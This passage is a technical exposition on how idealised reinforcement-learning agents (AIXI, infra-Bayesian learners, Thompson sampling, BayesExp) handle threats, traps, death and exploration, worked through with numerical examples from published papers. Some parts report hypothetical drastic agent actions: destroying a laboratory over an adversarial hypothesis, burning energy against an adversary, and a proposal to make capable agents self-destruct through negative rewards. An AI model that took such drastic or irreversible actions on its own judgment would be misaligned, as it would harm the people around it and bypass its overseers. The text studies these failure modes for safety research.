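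The other case is the worry about burning energy to keep it from an adversary. Diffractor considered a hypothesis E, on which things can go worse the more energy is available, and a hypothesis N, on which the world behaves normally. Acting normally scores 0 under E and 1 under N. Burning energy scores $x_E$ under E and $x_N$ under N. The agent acts normally when

$$w_N(1-x_N) \ge w_E\,x_E$$

The left side is the weighted loss from burning energy in the normal world, and the right side is the weighted gain from burning it in the dangerous one. If burning energy has about the same value $x$ in both worlds, the condition reduces to $w_N \ge x$. An agent that could get a value of 0.3 in either world by burning energy would therefore act normally as long as N's weight was at least 0.3.

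A pure maximin agent with E and N in one set would burn the energy, because its worst case would be 0.3 if it did and 0 if it didn't. Diffractor thought that an infra-Bayesian agent with more than two options would probably act normally at first and start burning energy only if things seemed to be going badly.

### Objections to assuming the worst

Another objection in the discussion was that worst cases can be arbitrarily different from average ones. In the worst case, a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans their life around that. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either, because it uses maximin only within each hypothesis and has a prior over many hypotheses. One of these can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that the limit holds.

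For example, a set might contain every environment in which the probability of a stroke is at most one in a million. Even if a stroke reduces the payoff from 1 to 0, the worst environment in the set lowers a policy's expected payoff by at most one millionth. Kosoy summarized the approach as assuming the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable.

Another reader worried that an agent that understood most of physics but not one fundamental particle might treat data from a particle experiment as the work of an adversary and blow up the laboratory. Kosoy answered that infra-Bayesian agents start with a prior over hypotheses, some of which involve much less Knightian uncertainty than others, rather than starting with complete Knightian uncertainty and gradually reducing it.

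This is a good answer to the objection that the agent must always prepare for the worst imaginable world. By the formula from the energy case, the agent would destroy the laboratory only if the weighted gain under the adversarial hypothesis exceeded the weighted loss under the others. But this answer relies on the prior giving such hypotheses little weight, and a prior that favours one of them can still make the agent act drastically.

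Someone also asked why the rule had to assume the worst case, since assuming the best case might work just as well with suitable changes elsewhere in the theory. Kosoy answered that worst-case reasoning provides a kind of guarantee that best-case reasoning does not. If the agent can learn its hypotheses and the true environment belongs to one of them, a sufficiently patient agent eventually does at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

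The guarantee is weaker before the agent has learned anything. When the grouped set has weight $q = 0.2$, the agent follows d and receives 0 if A is true, although a maximin agent restricted to that set could have secured 0.489. The agent accepts that risk for the ordinary payoff because it gives the set so little weight.

### Where the weights should stop

Infra-Bayesianism needs a principle for deciding which uncertainties get weights. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) separate cases in which one can reasonably choose a prior from those in which there are no grounds for one. This distinction doesn't settle how to classify a disputed case.

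Kosoy gave a more specific criterion in the AXRP interview, based on computational complexity. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0, and the others follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. Any probability distribution the agent can work with makes definite predictions about the complex bits, which may be badly wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the zeros and leave the other bits unspecified. The agent then assigns weights only to the regularities it can describe.

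This criterion gives little protection against doom hypotheses. The threat attached to "always go left" has a short program that is easy to run, so there is no computational reason to deny it its own weight. Diffractor's proof applies once such threats have separate weights.

The set of all doom hypotheses is also easy to describe, and the agent could include it as another hypothesis. If the punishment is 0, every fixed sequence scores 0 on this set, as it did for the pure maximin agent, so an agent that can't randomise ignores the set. The individual doom hypotheses keep their own weights and still affect the agent's choice.

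A natural prior might give the troublesome hypotheses little weight. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers this possibility for an agent that receives messages in Morse code. One of the agent's two actions carries a larger penalty than the other, and some observations are pleasant and others are painful. In reality, its actions don't affect what it observes. But the observations spell out a promise of a long run of pleasant observations if the agent keeps taking the action with the larger penalty until a certain turn. The promise proves false, and the next message contains an apology and a new promise.

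A Bayesian agent can repeatedly fall for false promises in Morse code if its prior gives relatively high weight to the promises being true and very little to any other explanation of the code. An infra-Bayesian agent can make the same mistake. If nothing constrained the observations, the worst environment would deliver only painful ones, so a long message in Morse code is strong evidence for a hypothesis that requires the message. If the only such hypotheses with much weight also require the promise to come true, the agent complies. None of these hypotheses involves permanent ruin, so a contrived prior can influence the agent even without doom hypotheses.

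*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* suggests that a simplicity prior over infra-Bayesian hypotheses, modelled on Solomonoff's, might remove the problem, but adds that it might do the same for a Bayesian agent. The designer would then no longer have to draw the line by hand, but the choice of reference machine would affect where it fell.

### A working infra-Bayesian learner

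Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It can combine hypotheses by taking their weighted average or by putting them into a set without weights and using the worst member. Designers can nest the two methods in any order. With a single weighted average, the learner behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four slot-machine problems.

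In one experiment without weights, the agent chooses between two slot machines whose chances of paying 1 may change at every step. It knows only that the first machine's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, while always playing the first machine can lead to a regret of 0.5. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine.

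Their "trap bandit" is closer to a threat. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has weights for which machine pays more, but not for whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents have weights for both. Some of them choose greedily, and others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

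| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
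| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 plays in which each play of the trapped machine has a 1% chance of catastrophe. One play of that machine would then have an expected regret of $1000 \times 0.01 - 0.4 = 9.6$, which is the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds. An agent that played the trapped machine 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, close to the catastrophe rates of the Bayesian agents with the wrong prior.

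On these figures, an agent that knew which machine paid more and considered only its next play would avoid that machine if $9.6\alpha > 0.4(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of a risky world. This holds when $\alpha$ is above 4%. The experiment's two priors, 1% and 99%, fall on either side of that threshold, so the Bayesian agents begin with opposite preferences. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a value to $\alpha$, so it cannot get it wrong, and its worst case is always the risky world.

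Leaving out the weight leads to high regret when most worlds are safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret there was 39.6, which is 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Each play on the worse machine adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent chose that machine on about 99 plays out of 100. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unweighted uncertainty protects against a badly wrong prior about risk, but only when the designer has correctly identified the risk as the thing to leave unweighted.

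The problem is also stateless, so each play starts afresh. A catastrophe reduces the reward by 1,000 once and doesn't affect later rewards, so the trap is not a doom hypothesis. The trap bandit also has no competing threats that call for different long sequences of actions. The limitations Aryal and colleagues list include small hypothesis spaces and regret that still grows in proportion to the number of steps. They name multi-step decisions as future work. The simplest test of a doom hypothesis would add one bit of memory to the slot machines to record whether the agent had ever played the forbidden one.

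## Checking whether experience frees the agent

Suppose the slot machines did have an extra bit of memory, and playing the forbidden machine once would stop all later payouts. An agent that never played that machine would see the same payouts whether or not the bit existed, so it could never find out if the threat was real. If it played the machine and then won something, it would know at once that the threat was false.

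### Obeyed and defied threats

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change only when the hypotheses give different probabilities to what the agent observes. For a threat $T$ and a harmless world $H$, the odds after a history $h$ are

$$\frac{w_T(h)}{w_H(h)} = \frac{w_T}{w_H}\cdot\frac{T(h)}{H(h)}$$

where $T(h)$ and $H(h)$ are the probabilities of the observations and rewards in $h$, given the agent's actions.

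Let $H$ be the ordinary hypothesis used earlier, which gives a reward of 0.9 on every step that follows d and 0.5 on every other step. Let $T$ give 0.5 as long as the agent follows b and 0 forever once it deviates. $T$ has a weight of 0.3, $H$ has a weight of 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is on a hypothesis that always gives 0.2.

The agent begins with b because, under $T$ and $H$ together, b contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and d contributes only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If $H$ is true, the first reward is 0.5, which refutes the constant hypothesis and raises the weights of $T$ and $H$ to 0.75 and 0.25. The odds between them stay at three to one however many times the agent takes b, because both hypotheses predict the same reward for b. Staying with b is worth 0.5 and switching to d is worth 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the agent stays with b and loses 0.4 per step forever.

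If $T$ has weight 0.1 and $H$ has weight 0.3, d contributes 0.27 and the agent starts with d. The reward of 0.9 then refutes $T$ after one step.

Experience can refute a cruder threat even when the agent obeys it. Hypothesis B in the running example predicts a reward of 1 for following b, so a reward of 0.5 refutes it. If the agent obeys, only threats that predict the rewards it actually gets remain unrefuted. A universal mixture always contains some of these, because it includes programs that imitate a computable environment until the agent departs from a computable policy $\pi$ and then punish it forever.

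Under Solomonoff's prior, the imitation needs about $K(\pi)$ more bits than the original environment, plus a constant. The earlier comparison of program lengths showed that even ten extra bits leave a threat very little influence. A threat can therefore have too little influence to change what the agent does, even if obeying it could never refute it.

The dogmatic prior gives such an imitation, $\nu$, most of the weight. For every obedient history, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$. Leike and Hutter use this to calculate the weight of $\nu$ after any such history:

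$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The weight on $\nu$ is the same after the agent has obeyed for a million steps as it was at the start. The agent still learns a great deal, because weight within $\xi$ moves to the environments that predict best. But $\nu$ gives the same improved predictions, so what the agent learns is never evidence against the threat.

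The agent would need to deviate only once to test $\nu$, because anything other than a blank observation with a reward of 0 would then reduce the weight of $\nu$ to zero. This is why some proposed remedies force the agent to explore. Refutation takes a little longer if an ordinary world can also produce a blank observation with a reward of 0. If it does so half the time, each such step doubles the odds in favour of $\nu$, but the first reward of 1 refutes it, which takes two steps on average.

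One deviation can also test many doom hypotheses at once. Suppose a hundred of them each require a different first action and predict immediate punishment for any other. An agent that takes an action none of them requires and receives an ordinary reward has refuted all hundred. Any hypothesis that does require that action remains untested until the agent deviates from its sequence.

### What AIXI learns about its own actions

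AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth along the path it takes. If the true environment $\mu$ is computable and never stops producing output, the expected sum of the squared errors in these forecasts is at most $\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, a bound used in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016).

For an environment with a 100-bit description, the limit is about 69. A forecast that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of errors of that size is at most about 6,900, however long AIXI runs. The bound holds for any sequence of actions, but it covers only forecasts about the sequence AIXI actually follows.

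Leike and Hutter describe this as learning "only on policy", meaning that AIXI learns the value of its own actions but generally not of actions it doesn't take. In the example above, the agent knows after one step that b is worth 0.5. It still values d at 0.225, although d is really worth 0.9.

They also cite Laurent Orseau, who showed that AIXI does not approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Their explanation is that an agent that acts on a prior, even a universal one, explores too little, so AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely.

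### Delayed punishments

A doom hypothesis can also delay the punishment. Suppose it predicts that rewards stay ordinary for $n$ steps after a deviation and are 0 from then on. Nothing the agent sees during those $n$ steps can refute the hypothesis. If the next reward is also ordinary, the hypothesis is false, but one with a longer delay may still be true.

Discounting limits the damage. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the steps after the first $n$ carry $0.99^n$ of the total value, so a punishment that starts after those $n$ steps can't take away more than that.

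| Delay in steps | Largest possible stake at 0.99 a step | Largest possible stake at 0.999 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.606 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a delay of 100 steps reduces what is at stake to about 37% of its original value, which can be enough to make the agent defy a threat it is certain of. Suppose b yields 0.5 forever, while d yields 0.9 for 100 steps and 0 afterwards. Then d is worth 0.9 × 0.634 = 0.571, compared with 0.5 for b, so the agent chooses d. With these rewards, it prefers d whenever the delay is at least 81 steps.

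Discounting also limits the combined effect of the endless threats with later due dates. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all the threats with delays of 500 steps or more can together change the value of a choice by at most 0.007. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is 0.606. A patient agent has more to lose from a punishment it can't yet rule out, although it also has more time to explore.

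Once the agent has defied a delayed threat, it can no longer affect the punishment. If it gives 30% weight to doom in 100 steps, it values ordinary rewards after that point at 70% of what they would otherwise be worth, so it has a reason to take rewards early.

### When the agent breaks out

As shown earlier, a dogmatic agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ leaves its policy only if, under the old mixture $\xi$, the value of deviating is more than 101 times the value of obeying.

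How long this takes depends on how quickly the policy's estimated value under $\xi$ falls. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1 and $\xi$ uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance that the next reward is 1 as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ rewards of 1 in $n$ steps. Suppose also that deviating is worth 0.9 under $\xi$. In the dogmatic mixture, deviating is then worth 0.9/101, or about 0.0089.

After $n$ steps without any reward, obeying is worth at least $1/(n+2)$. This bound doesn't fall below 0.0089 until $n$ reaches 111, so the agent obeys for at least 111 unrewarded steps. One reward raises the bound to $2/(n+2)$, and the agent then obeys for at least 223 steps in total. Each further reward adds about 112 steps.

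One reward in every hundred steps is therefore enough to keep the agent on its policy forever, even though its expected reward under $\xi$ would be ninety times as large if it followed another policy. To make the agent switch, someone would have to prevent even accidental rewards for more than a hundred steps, or for about 11,000 steps if $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

If the agent deviates from the sequence and receives an ordinary reward, $\nu$ is refuted and the agent returns to the old mixture. Agents that have received little reward are the most likely to discover that hell doesn't exist, because they have the least to lose by deviating.

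### Death and the evidence of survival

In hell, the agent keeps receiving rewards of 0 and can learn where it is. Death is different because the agent observes nothing afterwards. Martin and colleagues argue for interpreting AIXI's missing probability as a chance of death.

A risky environment can be compared with a safe twin, made by rescaling the probabilities of the possible observations so that they add up to 1. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the safe twin becomes more likely relative to the risky environment. Only AIXI's death could shift the odds the other way, and AIXI can't learn from its own death.

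Suppose an agent starts with equal weights on a safe environment and a risky one, where each step carries a 10% chance of death. After surviving 20 steps, the agent gives the risky environment a weight of $0.9^{20}/(1+0.9^{20})$, or about 11%. After 50 steps, the weight is about 0.5%. If the agent is in the risky environment, its chance of death on the next step is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death goes to zero along the path it takes, whether the true environment is safe or not.

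Experience makes AIXI too confident about the risks it runs, but this confidence doesn't extend to actions it avoids. In their example, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience fits a world with a deadly cliff and a world with a harmless one equally well. As they put it, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." Similarly, an agent that always obeys a threat doesn't learn from experience whether the threat is real.

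Martin and colleagues also prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards can't be negative, as long as some other action has positive value, and seeks death when all rewards are negative. Adding the same number to every reward normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but here it can, because death adds nothing to the total and so always has a value of 0. This makes death the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0.

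The same shift can reverse the effect of a threat. In an earlier example, the agent gave half its weight to a program that rewards a with 1 and otherwise stops, and half to the ordinary hypothesis. This made a worth 0.75 and d worth 0.45. If we subtract 1 from every reward, a is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, and d is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05. The agent then follows d, because stopping is now as good as the best reward.

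A doom hypothesis that keeps giving its lowest reward isn't affected, because the punishment shifts from 0 to −1 along with everything else. An agent that assumes the worst about missing probability, rather than treating it as death, would also assign it a reward of −1 and still follow a.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

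### Why no learner succeeds in every trap

In these examples, the agent fails to learn because it never runs the necessary test. But running the test can be just as bad. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In $E_1$, action 1 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, and action 2 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In $E_2$, action 1 leads to hell and action 2 leads to heaven.

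Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability $p$ and action 2 otherwise. The best attainable payoff is 1 in both environments, so the policy's regrets are

$$\text{regret in } E_1 = 1-p, \qquad\qquad \text{regret in } E_2 = p$$

These add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. A policy that doesn't randomise has a regret of 1 in one of the environments. The first reward reveals which environment it is, but by then the agent can't use the information.

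Learning theorists usually allow for early mistakes by asking what happens as the agent becomes more patient. A class of environments is learnable if there are policies, one for each discount factor, whose regret in every environment of the class goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. An agent that wastes ten plays on a bad slot machine loses at most 9.6% of the total value with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and about 1% with 0.999. In the heaven-and-hell pair, worst-case regret is at least ½ for every discount factor, so the pair isn't learnable.

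The running example isn't learnable either. Its sequences diverge at the first action, and the best mix found earlier still has a worst-case regret of 24/47, however patient the agent is.

If a class of countably many environments is learnable, Bayes-optimal policies are guaranteed to learn it under any prior that gives every environment a positive weight, even if the weights are very lopsided. *Performance guarantees* calls such a prior "non-dogmatic". The term is misleading, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also gives every environment a positive weight. Their prior is still harmful because the guarantee doesn't cover AIXI's class, which contains traps and so isn't learnable.

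A class of slot-machine problems is always learnable. So is a class of environments with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. These conditions rule out permanent punishment, much as the ergodic condition discussed earlier does.

### How an infra-Bayesian agent updates

Updating a set of environments is harder than updating a prior. When a Bayesian agent applies Bayes' rule and then takes the best action, it follows the plan that looked best at the start, but a worst-case agent that updates each environment separately can abandon its own plan.

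This happens in the coin game from Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction. The best worst-case plan is to say "tails" every time. But once the coin lands heads, saying "heads" earns a reward of 1 in COPY and saying "tails" earns 0, while in REVERSE HEADS the rewards are swapped. Both answers now have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

To stay with its plan, the agent also has to count what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Saying "tails" in that case adds 0.5 to its expected payoff in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Its answer to heads adds another 0.5 or 0.

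| Answer to heads | Payoff in COPY | Payoff in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. In general, it keeps two numbers for each environment: the probability $m_\nu$ that the environment gave to what the agent has seen, and the expected payoff $b_\nu$ from the things that might have happened but didn't. It then chooses the continuation that maximises

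$$\min_\nu\,\big(b_\nu + m_\nu V_\nu\big)$$

where $V_\nu$ is the expected payoff given what the agent has seen. If one environment gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, the agent's next choices matter fifty times as much in the former. The term $b_\nu$ is needed because, without it, the latter would look like the worst case merely for having made the observation unlikely. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions.

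Consistency doesn't free the agent from a threat it obeys. Suppose the set consists of $T$ and $H$ from the start of this section. Obeying has a worst case of 0.5 and deviating has a worst case of 0. While the agent follows b, both environments give probability 1 to everything it sees, so it faces the same comparison at every step and never switches to d.

If something forces the agent to follow d for one step and the reward is 0.9, $T$ is refuted, but the agent is still indifferent between d and every other continuation. The observation had probability 0 under $T$, so $m_T = 0$, and $b_T = 0$ because under $T$ the agent would have received 0 forever. The worst case of the original plan is therefore 0 whatever the agent does next. A Bayesian agent would follow d from then on. An infra-Bayesian agent would do the same if $H$ also had its own weight in the prior, because the set would then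 add the same amount to every option.

*Performance guarantees* describes a similar indifference. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns, but expects the worst of everything it has no model for. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket, and the day is now better than any of its hypotheses allows. It has no plan for such a day, so it might as well touch the stove. The problem disappears if the agent has a hypothesis that accounts for most of its good luck.

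How much an infra-Bayesian agent can learn also depends on what its sets leave unspecified. Diffractor contrasted two hypotheses about a coin whose tosses the agent has to predict. In the first, the coin has an unknown but fixed bias, which the agent can learn from past tosses. In the second, the bias can change at every toss, so past tosses give no information about the next one, and no strategy helps in the worst case.

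### Why infra-Bayesianism leaves traps alone

Kosoy has described infra-Bayesianism as, to a first approximation, orthogonal to the problem of traps. The theory helps agents that lack a full description of the true environment, but the heaven-and-hell pair is difficult even for an agent that has exactly the right two hypotheses.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes the same separation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can consist of a single environment, so $E_1$ and $E_2$ can be two infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and the proof above applies unchanged. The post calls traps a big open question for both theories, since the real world is full of them, and restricts its results to learnable classes. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction to the theory, covers traps in its summary of ordinary reinforcement learning, before bringing in infra-Bayesian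 ideas.

Putting $E_1$ and $E_2$ in the same set removes the regret, but only because infra-Bayesian regret compares a policy's worst case with the best worst case available. If the agent doesn't randomise, it can guarantee only 0, so both actions have zero regret. The class is then learnable, even though the agent may still stay in hell forever.

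## Changing the prior, the exploration or the decision rule

A designer who wants to stop an agent from obeying false threats can restrict the choice of prior, make the agent explore, or change the rule by which it picks a policy. But some threats may be true, and a remedy that makes the agent defy false threats can also make it defy true ones, unless something outside the agent helps it tell them apart.

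### Restricting the choice of machine

The dogmatic prior needs a reference machine with a short program for one particular threat. To exclude such machines, a designer could start from a trusted machine $U$ and accept another machine $U'$ only if short translation programs exist in both directions. If $U'$ can imitate $U$ with $b$ extra bits, programs grow by at most $b$ bits when moved to $U'$, so every hypothesis keeps at least about $2^{-b}$ of its weight. A short program for imitating $U'$ on $U$ limits how much arbitrary detail $U'$ can have built in.

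Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on both translations for the machines behind their two bad priors.

| Bad prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Extra bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of $m$ steps | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior for policy $\pi$ and threshold $\varepsilon$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

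The requirement works well against the indifference prior. Every program on that prior's machine is longer than $m$ bits, so a limit of 100 bits excludes the machine for any agent that cares about more than 100 steps.

It hardly affects the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, running $U$ on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits. Even a limit of one bit would be too loose for the running example, because it allows $\varepsilon = 1/2$, which gives the threat $\nu$ two thirds of the weight. Sequence d is then worth 0.23 and b only 0.51/3 = 0.17, so the agent still follows d, the worst of the four sequences by the original weights.

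The other direction depends on $K(\pi)$, the length of the shortest program for the policy. A limit there can exclude dogmatism about a policy that takes thousands of bits to describe, but not about policies like "do nothing" or "always go left", which take very few.

Both limits also depend on $U$ itself being a good machine. If $U$ were dogmatic, they would admit machines similar to it. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a starting point. He imagined moving at random between universal machines, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that such moves leave unchanged. The machines with high probability would have been the natural ones, but he found that no stationary distribution exists.

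In a 2015 online discussion of Leike and Hutter's result, one participant guessed that an ordinary programming language such as C++ would be safe as long as nobody had built anything strange into it, but added that nobody knew whether this was true. As shown earlier, whether a language is safe depends largely on how much longer the programs for threats are than those for ordinary hypotheses.

### Making the agent explore

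Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate exploration component to AIXI, so that the agent tests its beliefs whatever its prior. The usual goal is asymptotic optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that this gap, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero.

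Occasional random actions aren't enough. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and there is something worth discovering only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of these steps at which the agent explores is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it may miss all of them.

Thompson sampling, which some of the slot-machine agents described earlier used, does work. The agent draws an environment at random, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again, with the intervals between draws growing over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain informally why this works. The weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent draws it infinitely often and learns what results the best policy gives. Whenever the agent draws an environment in which another policy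 wrongly appears better, it tries that policy and learns that it isn't.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced and Leike revised in his thesis, explores in order to learn. When it expects a burst of exploration to change its weights by more than a threshold, it follows the most informative policy it can find. The threshold falls over time, but there is only a finite amount to learn, so bursts of exploration become less frequent. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of reference machine.

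The two hypotheses from the previous section show how both methods deal with a threat. Under the threat $T$, b gives a reward of 0.5 and any other action leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the harmless world $H$, d gives 0.9 and every other action gives 0.5. With weights of 0.75 on $T$ and 0.25 on $H$, a Bayesian agent always takes b.

On each draw, a Thompson sampler has a one in four chance of picking $H$ and following d. After 20 draws, the chance that it has never tried d is about 0.3%. BayesExp would gain about 0.81 bits of information by deviating, because the next reward shows which hypothesis is true. It deviates once its threshold falls below that gain. If a dogmatic prior gives $T$ about 99% of the weight, the gain is only about 0.08 bits, but the threshold eventually falls below that too.

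Deviating frees the agent if $H$ is true and leaves it receiving 0 forever if $T$ is true. Asymptotic optimality doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because every policy has a value of 0 once the agent is in hell, so the agent is acting as well as it can. The standard is even easier to meet in the running example, where no choice after the first action can improve the agent's position under A, B or C. Even an agent that picks the wrong sequence therefore meets the standard immediately after its first action.

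Leike and Hutter's paper lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but it considers only policies that don't randomise. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent called Inq that achieves it, as long as its horizon is bounded. Inq explores at random, and is more likely to begin an expedition when it expects to learn more from it. The 2019 paper leaves open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can do the same.

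### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp must sometimes take actions to which it assigns a very high probability of extreme harm or danger. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is true of asymptotically optimal agents in general, given one assumption about the true environment.

Their proof uses the opposite of a doom hypothesis. Suppose an agent has tried some plan a hundred times and decides never to try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives a reward of 1 forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't give up on the plan. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must follow every computable plan for any chosen number of steps, infinitely often, as long as the circumstances for starting it keep recurring.

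One of those plans may destroy the agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. When the event is the agent's destruction, they call its inaccessibility incapacitation, because an agent free to act in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker because the event may remain accessible on rare occasions.

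The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers the agent a value approaching 1. Without this assumption, an agent already receiving nearly perfect rewards would have little reason to look for heaven elsewhere. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the assumption fails.

This makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of ½, and a risky one gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the risky action never giving 1 and ¼ to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining ¼ over later starting points. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the beginning is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

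If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so a Bayesian agent stops. If the action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will miss half of its possible reward from then on. An asymptotically optimal agent would find the better action, but it would also keep testing every other risky action.

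### Acting on the best case

An optimistic agent explores without setting aside time for experiments. It assumes that the most favourable hypothesis for each policy is true:

$$\text{Optimism:}\quad \max_\pi \max_{\nu\in E} V_\nu^\pi$$

The optimistic rule replaces the minimum in the maximin formula with a maximum. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, defend it by relaxing the axioms of rational choice much as Gilboa and Schmeidler do, but in the opposite direction. They argue that optimism makes sense for an agent that can't plan its whole life at once and will face many similar choices.

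They contrast optimism with pure exploration, which they regard as irrational. Suppose one option has a return between 0 and 0.3 and another has a return between 0.7 and 0.8. A pure explorer may pick the first because it is more uncertain, even though its best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimist would pick the second. But it would prefer a third option with a return between 0.2 and 0.85 to both, even though, under uniform beliefs, the third option's expected return is only 0.525, compared with 0.75 for the second.

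An optimist judges each sequence by its best case, the highest reward that any hypothesis predicts for it, and ignores predictions of doom. With $T$ and $H$, the best case is 0.5 for b and 0.9 for d, so the optimist follows d at once, however much weight $T$ has. In the running example, the best case is 1 for a, b and c, and 0.4 for d. The optimist is indifferent between a, b and c because each is required by a hypothesis that predicts a perfect reward for following it.

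Sunehag and Hutter also propose a version of AIXI that has several priors and values each policy by the prior most favourable to it. In the running example, suppose this optimistic agent has both the original mixture $\xi$ and the dogmatic mixture $\xi'$. It values b at 0.51 and d at 0.23, so it follows b. Adding one reasonable prior is therefore enough to make the optimistic agent ignore this threat. A pessimistic agent, which uses the less favourable prior for each policy, would value b at 0.005 and follow d, so adding one dogmatic prior is enough to make it comply.

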